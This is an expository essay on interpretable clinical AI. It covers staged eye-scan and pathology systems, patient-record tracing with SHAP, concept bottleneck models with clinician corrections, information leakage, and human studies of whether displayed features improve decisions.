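In 2018 Moorfields expected clinical trials and regulatory approval to come next. If the trials succeeded, the hospital could use the product free for five years at all 30 of its UK sites, according to Moorfields Eye Hospital's *DeepMind Updates* (2019). The project moved to Google Health in 2019. In February 2025 Pearse Keane, the ophthalmologist who started the collaboration, said the algorithm was still not in routine use. In an interview with Jones (2025), *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*, he listed the obstacles: someone has to rewrite experimental code to the standard of a medical device, collect clinical evidence in different regions, find a business model and settle who is liable. Regulators also want evidence for every make of scanner that a company claims its software runs on. Keane called these systems "quite brittle" in that respect,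 which fits the scanner experiment.

For a British trial of the system, researchers recruited people between 2021 and 2023 whom high-street optometrists suspected of having retinal disease. The system could process scans from only 204 of the 396 participants, as Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*, report. Even among images from the two makes of scanner that it supported, 30% had an unsuitable size or format. Where it did work, it recommended a referral for 96% of the people who needed one, but it cleared only 20% of those who didn't. (Few participants needed no referral, so the second figure is uncertain.)

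The map was probably not the main reason for the unnecessary referrals. When Sharma and colleagues rescored the system against its own preset rules for which findings call for a referral, every referral it recommended was correct. The hospital's experts had also considered the patient's history and wishes, which are not in a scan. The trial's companion paper, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease* (2025), likewise attributes the system's poorer results to the difference between clinical judgement and fixed rules. But some of the errors occurred before the referral step, when the system detected only 68% of the retinal diagnoses that the clinicians had made, or 83% under the rule-based standard.

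Some later eye software has a much simpler second stage. In one system for monitoring treatment of wet macular degeneration, in which leaking vessels damage the macula, a network outlines the fluid in and under the retina. The software then compares the amount of fluid with a threshold to classify the disease as active or stable. A doctor can inspect the outline and check by arithmetic whether the amount of fluid crosses the threshold. In Eye News' *AI can identify treatment gaps for patients with macular disease study shows*, Keane, the senior author of a study of this system, describes the study as the first published comparison of autonomous AI monitoring with standard NHS care across several centres.

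Developers can also validate the first stage on its own. In the 2026 study *Deep Learning-Based Automated Detection, Segmentation, and Quantification of Retinal Fluid*, two experienced graders reviewed the outlines drawn by a program called Skopix and corrected them by hand, and a senior specialist settled their disagreements. The researchers then compared the program's fluid volumes with the corrected ones. Correcting a finished outline is close to what a clinician would do in practice, but this method may slightly overstate the software's accuracy because graders are likely to leave a debatable edge where it is.

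### Counting cells on a slide

In pathology the intermediate stage can be a list of numbers. Diao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable image features derived from densely mapped cancer pathology slides*, predict molecular traits of tumours from digital microscope slides. Networks first label the cells and tissues on the slide. Software turns the labels into 607 features that describe them, and a further model makes its prediction from the features. A feature of this kind might be

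density of immune cells = immune cells inside the tumour ÷ area of the tumour

A pathologist knows what this means and can look at the slide to see whether the software has labelled a given cell correctly. A slide can hold hundreds of thousands of cells, so the pathologist can realistically check only a sample. If they look at 200 cells that the software has labelled as immune cells and find 10 mistakes, then roughly 5% of the software's immune-cell labels are wrong. This error rate doesn't include immune cells that the software missed. The pathologist would have to look for those among all the other cells.

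The pathologist also depends on the features more than the ophthalmologist depends on the map. An ophthalmologist can diagnose the eye from the scan and compare that diagnosis with the model's. A pathologist generally can't see a molecular trait on an ordinary slide, so they can check only the features on the spot and need a laboratory test to check the prediction itself.

A list of 607 features is too long to review for each patient. *Pathologist-interpretable breast cancer subtyping and stratification from AI-inferred nuclear features* (2025) uses 25, which its researchers chose after consulting a panel of pathologists. These features follow the three criteria of the Nottingham system for grading breast cancer: how abnormal the cell nuclei look, how many cells are dividing and how far the cells still form tubes. The researchers compared them with Diao's 607 features, another 90 that describe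 nuclei, and a control set of 512 network features that have no human-readable meaning. They also note that the annotations behind the two older sets of readable features remain proprietary. Outsiders can therefore use Diao's features but cannot examine the examples used to train the networks to label cells.

The last step can be a written rule instead of a model. The pathologist-in-the-loop proposal in *The key to an effective AI-powered digital pathology* takes meningioma, the most common primary brain tumour, as its example. Under the criteria it uses, a tumour is grade 2 if any one of these holds:

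- it invades the brain
- it has more than three dividing cells in ten high-power microscope fields
- it has at least three of five listed features, such as prominent nucleoli (dark spots in the cell nuclei) or areas of dead tissue
- it belongs to one of two particular subtypes

The software searches the slide for each of these and shows the pathologist what it finds. The pathologist confirms or rejects every finding and makes the diagnosis. Suppose the software marks four dividing cells in ten fields, and nothing else points to grade 2. If the pathologist decides that one of the four is a dying cell, the count falls to three and the tumour no longer qualifies as grade 2. Anyone who reads the file later can see that the grade depended on that cell and who rejected it.

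Few predictions in medicine have a rule like the criteria for meningioma, which pathologists had agreed on before anyone wrote the software. Most molecular traits, for example, have no comparable checklist.

### From a prediction back to the patient's record

Many clinical models use the patient's record rather than scans or slides, and the raw data in a record are already readable. But the data become hard to interpret when developers condense thousands of entries into features. A doctor knows what a pulse of 50 means, but may not know how to interpret a high "trend" in the pulse over a four-hour operation.

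Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *VBridge*, built a display to deal with this, together with clinicians at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. Their models predict five kinds of complication after heart surgery. For each feature, the software stores the path of calculations that leads back to the original entries. A doctor who wonders about a high average lactate level can click through to the measurements and see when during the operation it rose. For features such as a trend, the software also finds the period that mattered most. It replaces one short stretch of the record at a time with a straight line, recalculates the feature and notes the change:

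influence = (original value − new value) ÷ |original value|

This kind of tracing can reveal bad data. During development, Cheng and colleagues traced an apparent cardiac arrest to a faulty sensor. Kathryn's doctor would have needed a similar link to trace an overdose score back to a prescription for a dog.

The step from features to prediction is harder to follow. Software tried out eight types of model and picked the best performer for each complication, and VBridge explains the result with SHAP, a widely used post hoc method. SHAP divides a prediction among the features so that

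model's output = average output + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + …

where each φ is the contribution of one feature. To calculate it, the method works out how much the output changes when that feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be revealed.

A large φ is easy to misread, as one of the paper's two case studies illustrates. The models put a two-month-old baby at high risk, and the two largest contributions to the predicted heart complications came from the length of the operation and the time on the heart-lung machine, both unusually long. The clinician used VBridge to set each back to the normal range in turn. The prediction hardly changed, which would have surprised a doctor who had read the bars as a list of causes. The length of the operation now contributed much less, but the other factors were enough to keep the risk high.

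In the other case, a senior clinician reviewed an 11-month-old's record and thought complications unlikely, while the model predicted lung complications. Carboxyhaemoglobin, a blood measurement, was among the largest contributors to the prediction. The clinician knew it as a test for carbon monoxide poisoning and had never used it for this purpose. After confirming that the value was high, the clinician came to agree with the model and wanted to study the question further. Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the child developed complications. The clinician may have learned something from the model or may have talked themselves into agreeing with it, and checking the value against the record could not show which had happened.

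VBridge has nearly the opposite strengths to the pathology systems. It computes its features from the patient's record using ordinary arithmetic that anyone could repeat, without a network. The function that combines the features is opaque, and the doctor gets only a post hoc account of it. In the meningioma proposal, a network finds the features and a pathologist can apply the rule by hand. The eye-scan system uses a network at both stages, but an ophthalmologist who accepts the map from the first can usually work out a diagnosis without the second.

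The evidence that VBridge helps is thin. Both case studies involved clinicians who had helped develop it. Their comments were favourable, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone's decisions improved.

### When a stage can be checked

A clinician can check a stage only if its output is something a person can see, such as fluid under the retina or a dividing cell. Where regions of an eye scan are ambiguous, the ophthalmologist can't check the output this way, and the five maps can only show that the image isn't enough to decide what is there.

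The features also have to be sufficient, meaning that they contain everything in the raw data that bears on the answer. In symbols,

P(answer | features, raw data) = P(answer | features)

If this holds, someone who knows the features learns nothing more about the answer from the scan. The equal error rates of the staged and end-to-end networks suggest that the 15 tissue labels nearly meet this condition for referral decisions based on a scan alone. The labels are not enough for decisions that also depend on other information, as the British trial showed. De Fauw and colleagues also expect the map to be inadequate for some other diseases, because it gives each point a single label and so cannot represent matters of degree, such as inflammation. They suggest adding labels or channels, which would probably improve accuracy, but a clinician could check these additions only if they also corresponded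 to something visible.

A clinician who checks the map may also find that part of it is clearly wrong. De Fauw and colleagues suggest that the ophthalmologist could then discard the referral suggestion, which avoids the error but leaves the patient without a corrected suggestion. To get one, the clinician would have to redraw the faulty part of the map and run the second network again. Concept bottleneck models are designed to allow this kind of correction.

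## What happens when a clinician corrects a feature the model got wrong?

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named features, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those alone. For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the answer might be a grade of arthritis. In a concept intervention, a clinician who disagrees with the value of a concept replaces it with their own, and the model recomputes its answer. This takes far less work than redrawing part of a tissue map, because each concept is usually a single number.

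### Two functions and three ways to train them

The model consists of two functions. An encoder g turns the input x, such as an image, into a list of concept values c. A predictor f turns c into the answer y. Together they give

y = f(g(x))

A concept intervention changes one or more entries in c and reruns f. The encoder does not run again, so the new answer depends only on the values the clinician entered and any they left unchanged.

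Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave a recipe for turning an ordinary neural network into a model of this kind. Developers resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and during training they penalise any unit that disagrees with its concept's label. Each training example therefore needs concept labels as well as the right answer. The two functions can learn in three ways:

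- Independent training: the encoder learns to predict the concept labels from the images, and the predictor learns to compute the answer from the true labels. In use, the predictor receives the encoder's estimates instead, which it never met in training.
- Sequential training: developers train the encoder first and then train the predictor on its estimates, so the predictor can adjust to the encoder's usual mistakes. De Fauw and colleagues trained the second network of their eye-scan system on maps from the first in this way.
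- Joint training: both functions learn together, and a number λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer.

In joint training, developers minimise

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

If λ is small, the encoder can distort the concepts wherever that improves the answer.

Koh and colleagues tried all three on 36,369 knee X-rays. Radiologists had recorded ten findings for each knee and graded the arthritis on a version of the scale that ran from 0 to 3. The joint and sequential models had a typical error of 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network, so the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. It did reduce accuracy slightly on photographs of 200 bird species, where the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the ordinary network misidentified 17.5%.

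The researchers then replaced predicted findings with the radiologists' values. Replacing just two of the ten reduced the typical error on the knees from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model did slightly worse than the others before any correction, but best once all ten values were right, because its predictor had learned from true values. (The choice of training may matter less in other settings. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) reports qualitatively similar results from interventions on independent and joint models.)

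One joint model, with λ set to 0.01, graded the knees slightly less accurately after the researchers inserted the true findings. Its units still had names such as "bone spurs", but their values no longer matched the names well. A radiologist would have seen the same list of findings as with any other version.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. A model estimates the probability that a skin lesion is a melanoma from two findings that a dermatologist can see under magnification. One is an atypical pigment network, an irregular mesh of brown lines. The other is a blue-white veil, which *CBVLM* (2025) describes as an opaque, bluish-white area that makes the lesion look hazy. The veil is among the findings that can support a diagnosis of melanoma, according to the background notes in *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026). The predictor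 is

log-odds of melanoma = −2 + 1.5 × (atypical network) + 2 × (blue-white veil)

The encoder scores the image 0.9 for the network and 0.8 for the veil. The log-odds are −2 + 1.35 + 1.6 = 0.95, so the probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.95), or about 0.72.

The clinician looks at the lesion and sees the irregular network but no veil. The pale patch in the photograph is glare from the lamp. They set the veil to 0, the log-odds fall to −0.65, and the probability falls to about 0.34. If the clinic's rule is to remove any lesion above 0.5, this one change reverses the recommendation. The record of the change contains the following:

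| | Model's reading | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical network | 0.9 | 0.9, left unchanged |
| Blue-white veil | 0.8 | 0, set by the clinician |
| Log-odds | 0.95 | −0.65 |
| Probability of melanoma | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| Reason | | "Glare from lamp, no veil on direct inspection" |

These entries, together with the image, the model version, the time and the clinician's name, let anyone redo the sum, see that the whole drop came from one judgement about the veil, and check that judgement against the image. If the lesion later turns out to be a melanoma, the hospital can tell whether the error came from a misread veil or bad weights. A record of a heat map and a veto would give the hospital much less evidence for working this out.

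This example requires a decision about what "unchanged" means. The clinician agreed that the network was there, so perhaps its value should now be 1, which would make the probability 0.38. The software therefore has to distinguish a finding that someone confirmed from one that nobody looked at. Koh and colleagues also point out that an intervention changes a value in the model, not in the patient. The 0.34 is an estimate for a lesion that never had a veil, not the effect of removing one.

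### Corrections without a clinician

Most published results on concept interventions come from simulations. In the knee experiment, a program looked up the recorded value of a finding and inserted it, and no radiologist used the model. Koh and colleagues saw hints in their results that a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, partly because most of the inserted values came from a single radiologist, but they said careful human studies were needed to show this. Such studies are still rare. In one, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let members of the public make the corrections.

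Inserting true labels gives something close to an upper bound on what a fallible clinician could achieve. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, estimated how far below that bound a fallible person might fall. They generated drawings of two types of fictional robot and set the rule that determines a robot's type from features such as the shape of its feet and head. A concept bottleneck model with the right list of features classified 84.5% of the robots correctly on its own and 92.0% after perfect corrections. An ordinary black-box network classified 88% correctly.

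Another simulated expert was right about each feature 80% of the time. Accuracy rose to 88.6% when this expert corrected at most one feature per robot, but was only 86.0% when the expert went through all the uncertain features, presumably because the expert overruled some values that the encoder had gotten right. In the simulation, the workflow did no better than a black box unless the expert was very accurate.

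An average error rate also doesn't show which features a checker gets wrong. Skirzyński and colleagues had a language model make the corrections, and like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the time. The simulated expert's corrections gave the bottleneck model 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have given, while the language model's gave 11%. The language model's mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot had knees, the same feature the encoder could not detect. A clinician's corrections would likewise help less if the clinician had trouble with the same findings as the software, even if they judged the other findings well.

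Developers sometimes restrict the predictor's weights to fit expert expectations, for example by requiring that a finding never lower the risk. Such a restriction on the knee feature forced its weight to zero. Before any corrections, the restricted model was more accurate than the unrestricted one because it ignored a feature that the encoder could not predict reliably. But correcting every feature improved its accuracy by only 1 to 2 points, compared with about 8 for the unrestricted model. A hospital that compared only their uncorrected accuracy would have chosen the model that gained less from its staff's corrections.

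A busy clinician can check only a few concepts, so the choice of concepts matters. In *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) approximated the predictor with a set of small decision trees that use on-or-off concept values. The trees show which combinations of concepts the answer is most sensitive to, and the software presents those to a person to check first. On bird photographs with altered backgrounds, the tree-based model needed corrections to 7 of these combinations to reach an accuracy that the original model reached with 30. Before correction, the tree-based model was less accurate than the original, at 47.9% compared with 51.8%. These corrections were also simulated.

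### When the value encodes more than the veil

So far the example has assumed that the veil value measures only the veil. Suppose that two lesions both have a faint bluish haze, and that an accurate veil value for each would be 0.6. The second lesion also has irregular streaks at its edge, which are another possible sign of melanoma but are not on the model's list of features. During joint training, the encoder learned to give lesions with streaks a higher veil value because this made the model's answers more accurate. It now gives the first lesion 0.6 and the second 0.8. With a network value of 0.9 for both lesions, the probabilities of melanoma are about 0.63 and 0.72.

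Both estimates may well be good. But the clinician sees "blue-white veil: 0.8", looks for a veil, decides the haze isn't one and sets the value to 0. The probability falls to 0.34 for both lesions. The correction also removes the streaks from the calculation, although nobody judged them absent, and only the veil appears in the record.

This is leakage, which is information about the answer that passes through concept values without belonging to the concepts' stated meaning. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines it formally. If c is the true label of a concept and ĉ is the model's representation of it, there is leakage when

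I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept's value can also carry information about another concept in the list, beyond any real association between the two.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digit images and had a model classify the remaining digits as odd or even. The model's only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". Both are false for every remaining image, so a predictor that used their stated meaning could only guess and would be right half the time, but the model was right 69% of the time.

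The encoder outputs a probability that depends on how much an image looks like a 4. A 9, for instance, looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. The predictor found a pattern in these small differences. Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the encoder first, without any reference to odd and even numbers, so joint training did not cause this. Independent training would prevent this particular problem, because the predictor would learn from true labels, which don't contain these differences.

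In another of their experiments, the right answer was yes if at least two of three independent facts were true, and the model's concept list contained only two of the facts. Those two facts settle the answer when they agree, but when they differ, it depends on the third, which the model should have to guess. The best possible AUC from the two true labels is therefore 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted the missing fact with an AUC of about 0.75, well above chance. When the researchers added a spare unit for the missing fact, the information did not reliably move there.

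Rounding each concept value to 0 or 1 is the simplest remedy. In the skin example, 0.6 and 0.8 both become 1, which removes the hidden difference between the lesions but also any real difference between a faint haze and an obvious veil. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tries to preserve the real differences by running the encoder many times with random units switched off, rounding each run and averaging the results. On artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the answer, accuracy correctly fell to about 50%.

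Mahinpei and colleagues doubt that rounding fully prevents leakage. They found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digit images than they expected. Pushing the concepts to be uncorrelated did not stop leakage either, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) define one score for leakage about the answer and another for leakage between concepts, and find that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when someone corrects it.

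### Missing concepts and doubtful labels

Encoders tend to leak mainly because concept lists are usually incomplete, so the named features don't contain enough information to determine the answer. A strict bottleneck can't use the missing information. On the bird photographs with a list of 22 concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's non-leaky model identified the species correctly 47.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for a model that could leak freely.

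Corrections can't make up for a missing concept. In one version of the robot experiment, the training images and the concept list included only six of the ten kinds of foot. For a robot with one of the other four, all six foot concepts were correctly marked "absent", so no correction could describe its feet. Even with every listed concept correct, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. A dermatologist using a list without streaks would have the same problem, but could still override the model's answer.

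Many concept labels are also unreliable. Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed 123 papers on these models, 72 of which used the bird photographs. The three skin datasets they list all have subjective concepts, and the labels in one, SkinCon, also contain errors or uncertainty. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a haze counts as a veil, there is no agreed true value to enter as the correction.

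Labelling medical images takes experts a lot of work because they have to record every concept for every image. *Learning Label-Efficient Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis via Semi-supervised Hypergraph Concept Bottleneck Model* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to need fewer labels, which fills in missing ones from similar scans that have them. The paper applies it to ultrasound scans for placenta accreta spectrum, in which the placenta grows too deeply into the wall of the womb and can cause dangerous bleeding. In the case the paper presents, an existing model trained with few concept labels overlooked lacunae (blood-filled spaces in the placenta), misread the space behind the placenta and then got the severity wrong. The new method got both the concepts and the severity right.

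Software can also label the concepts without any expert, but this went badly with the robots. When a general image-and-text model supplied the training labels, the bottleneck model was right 71.9% of the time. Replacing its concept values with true labels reduced that to 53.6%, not much better than tossing a coin. Skirzyński and colleagues traced the fall to leakage, and saw the same drop on two real datasets. (Language models can now extract concepts from clinical notes as well, which raises further problems of its own.)

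Even with a complete list and perfect labels, the encoder would still be a black box. In the invented case, the clinician can see that the veil value is wrong and may guess that glare caused it, but cannot use the model to confirm this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined encoders with heat maps and found that an encoder could predict a concept accurately without relying only on the relevant features of the image. Such an encoder can work well for years in one clinic and fail when the clinic buys a new camera, much as the eye-scan system did on an unfamiliar scanner.

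### Should a model use information that it does not show?

Many developers deliberately allow leakage to make up for incomplete concept lists. They give the predictor a bypass that carries extra information from the image alongside the named concepts. A popular variant replaces each concept's single number with a long list of numbers, which can hold the concept and much else. These models can match ordinary networks in accuracy. Koh and colleagues had already identified the drawback in 2020. If the predictor has another route to the image, it may also pick up the veil through that route, and correcting the veil value then changes only part of the veil's effect on the answer.

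Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that a bypass is especially risky when images differ from those in training. They added random specks to photographs and then corrected the concepts. A plain bottleneck model recovered completely once every concept was right, because its prediction then depended only on the corrected concepts. Models with a bypass did not recover completely, because the bypass still carried distorted information that the corrections could not remove. This is a serious weakness for clinical use, because a radiologist's corrections should help most on noisy scans that the radiologist can still read.

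Their remedy, MixCEM, trusts the extra information less when the encoder is unsure. It represents each concept as

fixed part + (1 − H) × image-specific part

where H is the uncertainty of the concept's predicted probability p. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the image-specific part vanishes. At p = 0.99, H is about 0.08 and nearly all of it remains. Unfamiliar images tend to produce uncertain concepts, so the bypass mostly closes when it is likely to mislead. MixCEM responded much better to corrections on damaged images than earlier models with a bypass, though it did not always recover fully. It may also fail when an image is so poor that the expert can't read the concept either. The experiments used birds, other animals, everyday objects and faces, and no medical images.

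A year later, Espinosa Zarlenga defended leakage in the position paper that supplied the definition above. He argues that real concept lists are typically incomplete, so banning leakage can make predictions much worse. He also argues that leaky models need not respond badly to corrections. He trained one with 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed units, adding a penalty for wrong answers when all the named concepts were set to their true values. It responded to corrections better than the non-leaky model and used the named concepts in much the same way. For a typical species, the two models shared 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, compared with 4.5 for two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting values.

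He calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the concept list leaves out and is stored separately from the values that a correction changes. In the skin example, the model would keep the veil's value at 0.6, with nothing added for the streaks, and store the streaks' contribution of 0.4 in log-odds separately. When the clinician removed the veil, the probability would fall to 0.44 instead of 0.34, because the streaks would still count.

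That is probably a better estimate, but it is harder to justify. The clinician sees an atypical network, no veil and a probability of 0.44, and cannot find out where the extra 0.4 came from. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list gives only a partial explanation in any model, leaky or not. This conflates two kinds of incompleteness. The concepts in a strict bottleneck leave out part of the disease, but the model calculates its output from them alone, so a clinician can truthfully say that it did not use streaks. If the model has a bypass, nobody can tell which other features contributed. A developer who needs the accuracy could at least display the hidden contribution separately, so that the clinician knows how much of the answer they have not checked.

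*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a position between the two camps. It holds that leakage about the answer can be useful if developers control it, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. On this view, a model might be allowed to use the streaks, but the veil value should never change because of the pigment network.

The conditions for benign leakage also don't guarantee that corrections are safe. Clinicians rarely correct every concept, and correcting only some of them can make an answer worse. Suppose the skin model gives a lesion 0.9 for an atypical network that isn't there and 0.3 for a veil that is. The two errors nearly cancel, so the model puts the probability of melanoma at 0.49, compared with 0.50 if both were corrected. If the lesion is a melanoma, a clinician who notices only the false network and correctly sets it to 0 makes the answer much worse,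 because the probability falls to 0.20.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, proved that corrections can do any amount of harm even when one of the two conditions holds exactly and the other almost exactly. The hidden units may have learned to compensate for the encoder's usual mistakes, and they continue to do so after someone corrects a mistake. The researchers also trained models on the bird photographs with Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty, then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts reduced the average error, but in 91.2% of the orders the error was at some point higher than before any correction.

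An order counts as harmful however small the rise in error, so that figure overstates the problem. Verghese and colleagues added a second penalty, which applies whenever one more true value increases the error. It cut the share of harmful orders to 51.4% and the average size of the worst rise by 93%, with almost no loss of accuracy. But just over half of the orders still contained a correction that increased the error, and a clinician with time for only two or three corrections cannot tell whether the last one did so.

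### How to test a displayed feature

A displayed feature is faithful if its value means what its name says and if the answer uses it in that sense. Comparing the values with clinicians' own readings, one feature at a time, is the obvious start. It would expose a feature like the robots' knees, which an average over all features can hide. But it would not detect the leakage in the skin example, because 0.6 and 0.8 both count as "veil present" and both would be scored as correct. Other tests look for leakage directly:

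- Return the model's own answers. Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each predicted concept to yes or no and entered the result as if a person had supplied it. This changes no judgement about any feature, so a large fall in accuracy means that the predictor was using something else in the numbers. A small fall is harder to interpret, because rounding also removes honest uncertainty.
- Insert the true values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares accuracy with the model's own concept values and with all the true ones. If the true values make the answers worse, the model relies on information outside the concepts.
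- Scramble the concepts. The same paper also breaks the link between concepts and images. A model that works through the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance, which is 10% for a task with ten classes. A type of model that takes its concepts from image-and-text software, without human labels, did much better than that and so leaked strongly.
- Predict one concept from another. Mahinpei and colleagues tried to recover each concept from the values of the others. If two findings are unrelated in patients, the value of one should reveal nothing about the other.

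For clinical use, testers should extend the test with true values by inserting the values a few at a time and in different orders, because a clinician will correct only a few. They should also repeat the test on images from every camera or scanner in use, since a bypass may do no harm until the images change.

A hospital could run the tests with rounded and true values itself, without access to the model's parameters, as long as the software lets staff enter concept values and shows the new answer. Most of the work would be in assembling a set of local images on which clinicians have recorded every finding on the list. The test that scrambles the concepts may require retraining the model, so the developer would generally have to run it.

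## Do inspectable features improve people's decisions?

A hospital can run these tests on a model without asking anyone to make a decision with it. They can show that a displayed feature means what its name says and that the answer depends on it, but finding out whether people decide better when they see the feature takes an experiment with people. The experiment also needs the right comparison. Someone who sees a model's answer together with its features may beat someone working alone simply because the answer is usually right. The benefit of the features themselves is

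accuracy with the answer and the features − accuracy with the answer alone

Few studies measure this difference. Bogani and colleagues did so for concept bottleneck models, with 705 members of the public.

### Emails and sparrows

Participants worked online and classified ten items each. One experiment used legitimate and fraudulent emails, and the other used photographs of two species of sparrow. Most people know what a suspicious email looks like, but the email concepts, such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", are open to interpretation. The bird concepts, such as a striped chest or a white throat, are easy to see even though the sparrows were unfamiliar. When two of the researchers separately judged which concepts were present, they agreed 90% of the time on the birds and 74% of the time on the emails.

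Each participant had one of four levels of support: none, the model's answer alone, the answer with six concepts marked as detected or not detected, or the same display with concepts that the participant could switch on or off to see whether the answer changed. The researchers picked the items so that the model was right about eight of the ten. They never told participants whether their own answers were right. The share of correct classifications was as follows:

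| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, participants did better with any of the three kinds of support than with none, and the three did not differ significantly from one another. On emails that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its answer classified 55% correctly, while those who also saw the concepts classified 68% correctly, about as well as people with no support. The concepts therefore seem to have offset the effect of seeing the wrong answer. But the model got only two emails in ten wrong, so this 13-point gain adds less than 3 points to overall accuracy. The gain was also barely significant, and participants who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better on the emails the model got wrong than those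 who saw only the answer.

With the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than people with no support, and the group that saw only the answer did not. But the concept groups scored 82% and 83%, compared with 79% for the answer-only group, and neither difference was significant, so these results don't establish that showing concepts helps more than showing the answer alone.

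The sparrow experiment also excluded 196 people who failed an attention check, 130 of them from the group with no support. The researchers later steered new recruits into the groups that were short of people, but they got the same results from the first 400 recruits, whom they had assigned entirely at random. Excluding more people from the group with no support may have left that group more attentive than the others, which would make the concepts look less useful than they are.

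### The people who never edited

About a third of the participants who could edit the concepts never did so (36% with the emails and 35% with the sparrows). As a group, participants left most of the model's mistakes in place, but they edited fairly selectively. They changed 33% of the sparrow concepts that the model had gotten wrong and 5% of those it had gotten right. For the emails, the figures were 22% and 9%.

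When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, the sparrow group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the 79% of the group that saw only the answer. This was the only significant advantage in overall accuracy over the answer alone in either experiment.

This result is fragile because people chose whether to edit. The published figures imply that those who never edited were right about 77% of the time. The answer-only group presumably included people who made equally little effort, but they couldn't be identified and excluded because that group had no option to edit. If excluding them had raised the group's accuracy by 3 points, as excluding non-editors did in the editing group, the gap would have returned to 4 points, which was not significant.

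Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole result, because the same exclusion did not produce a comparable improvement with the emails. Their supplementary tables weaken this argument. Before the exclusion, the odds of classifying an email correctly were about 1.15 times as high with editable concepts as with the answer alone, and afterwards they were about 1.4 times as high. That difference was not significant, but it was in the same direction as with the sparrows, as one would expect if people who edit are more careful. Researchers could settle the question by requiring a randomly chosen group of participants to review every concept.

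Editing may have another benefit, though the evidence for it is weaker. Among people who could see the sparrow concepts but not change them, each additional mistake in the display seemed to make them less likely to accept a correct answer. This did not happen among people who could edit, perhaps because they could fix the mistake and see that the answer stayed the same. The analysis was exploratory and the effect was small, but it suggests that a visibly wrong feature in a clinical display could lead a doctor to reject a correct recommendation.

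The experiments differed greatly from clinical work. Participants earned £1.30 and a chance of a £5 bonus, chose between two options and considered only six concepts. The researchers also removed the senders' addresses from the emails so participants could not use a clue that the model lacked. This tested the concepts better but excluded the kind of outside information that makes a clinician valuable as a checker, such as the catheter that Adam Hart noticed. Bogani and colleagues expect concepts to help most when users are unsure of the answer, so a specialist reading routine scans might gain less from them than these participants did.

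### Dermatologists with an editable model

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a very small test with specialists. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology diagnosed ten photographs each, all showing either a melanoma or a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth that can resemble melanoma. A concept bottleneck model trained on 22 skin concepts gave a second opinion, and the doctors could change the value of any concept with a slider. The model was right about seven of the ten photographs.

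The seven doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, and the five who did not were right 78.0% of the time. With so few doctors, these figures are compatible with the sliders raising accuracy by ten percentage points or lowering it by about as much.

The doctors made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes generally brought the concepts closer to the labels in the dataset, or at least no further away, yet the model's diagnoses mostly did not become more accurate. In the simulations by Koh and colleagues, correcting two findings on a knee X-ray noticeably improved the grade. In this study, real doctors corrected the concepts they thought mattered, but the model apparently gave those concepts little weight.

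Furby and colleagues also compared the doctors' diagnoses with the model's original ones. These matched for 82% of the photographs on which a doctor changed nothing, and for 66% of those on which a doctor changed a concept. The researchers take this as a sign that editing keeps doctors from trusting the model too much, because 66% is close to the model's true accuracy of 70%. But doctors are also more likely to edit concepts when they already disagree with the model, and this alone could produce the difference. After the edits, the model still agreed with the doctors on 66% of these photographs, so editing did not increase agreement.

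Bogani and colleagues point out that every doctor in this study saw the model's answer and its concepts and could edit the concepts. No group worked without the model, saw only its answer, or saw concepts that they could not edit. The doctors were right more often than the model, but the study doesn't show how often they would have been right without it.

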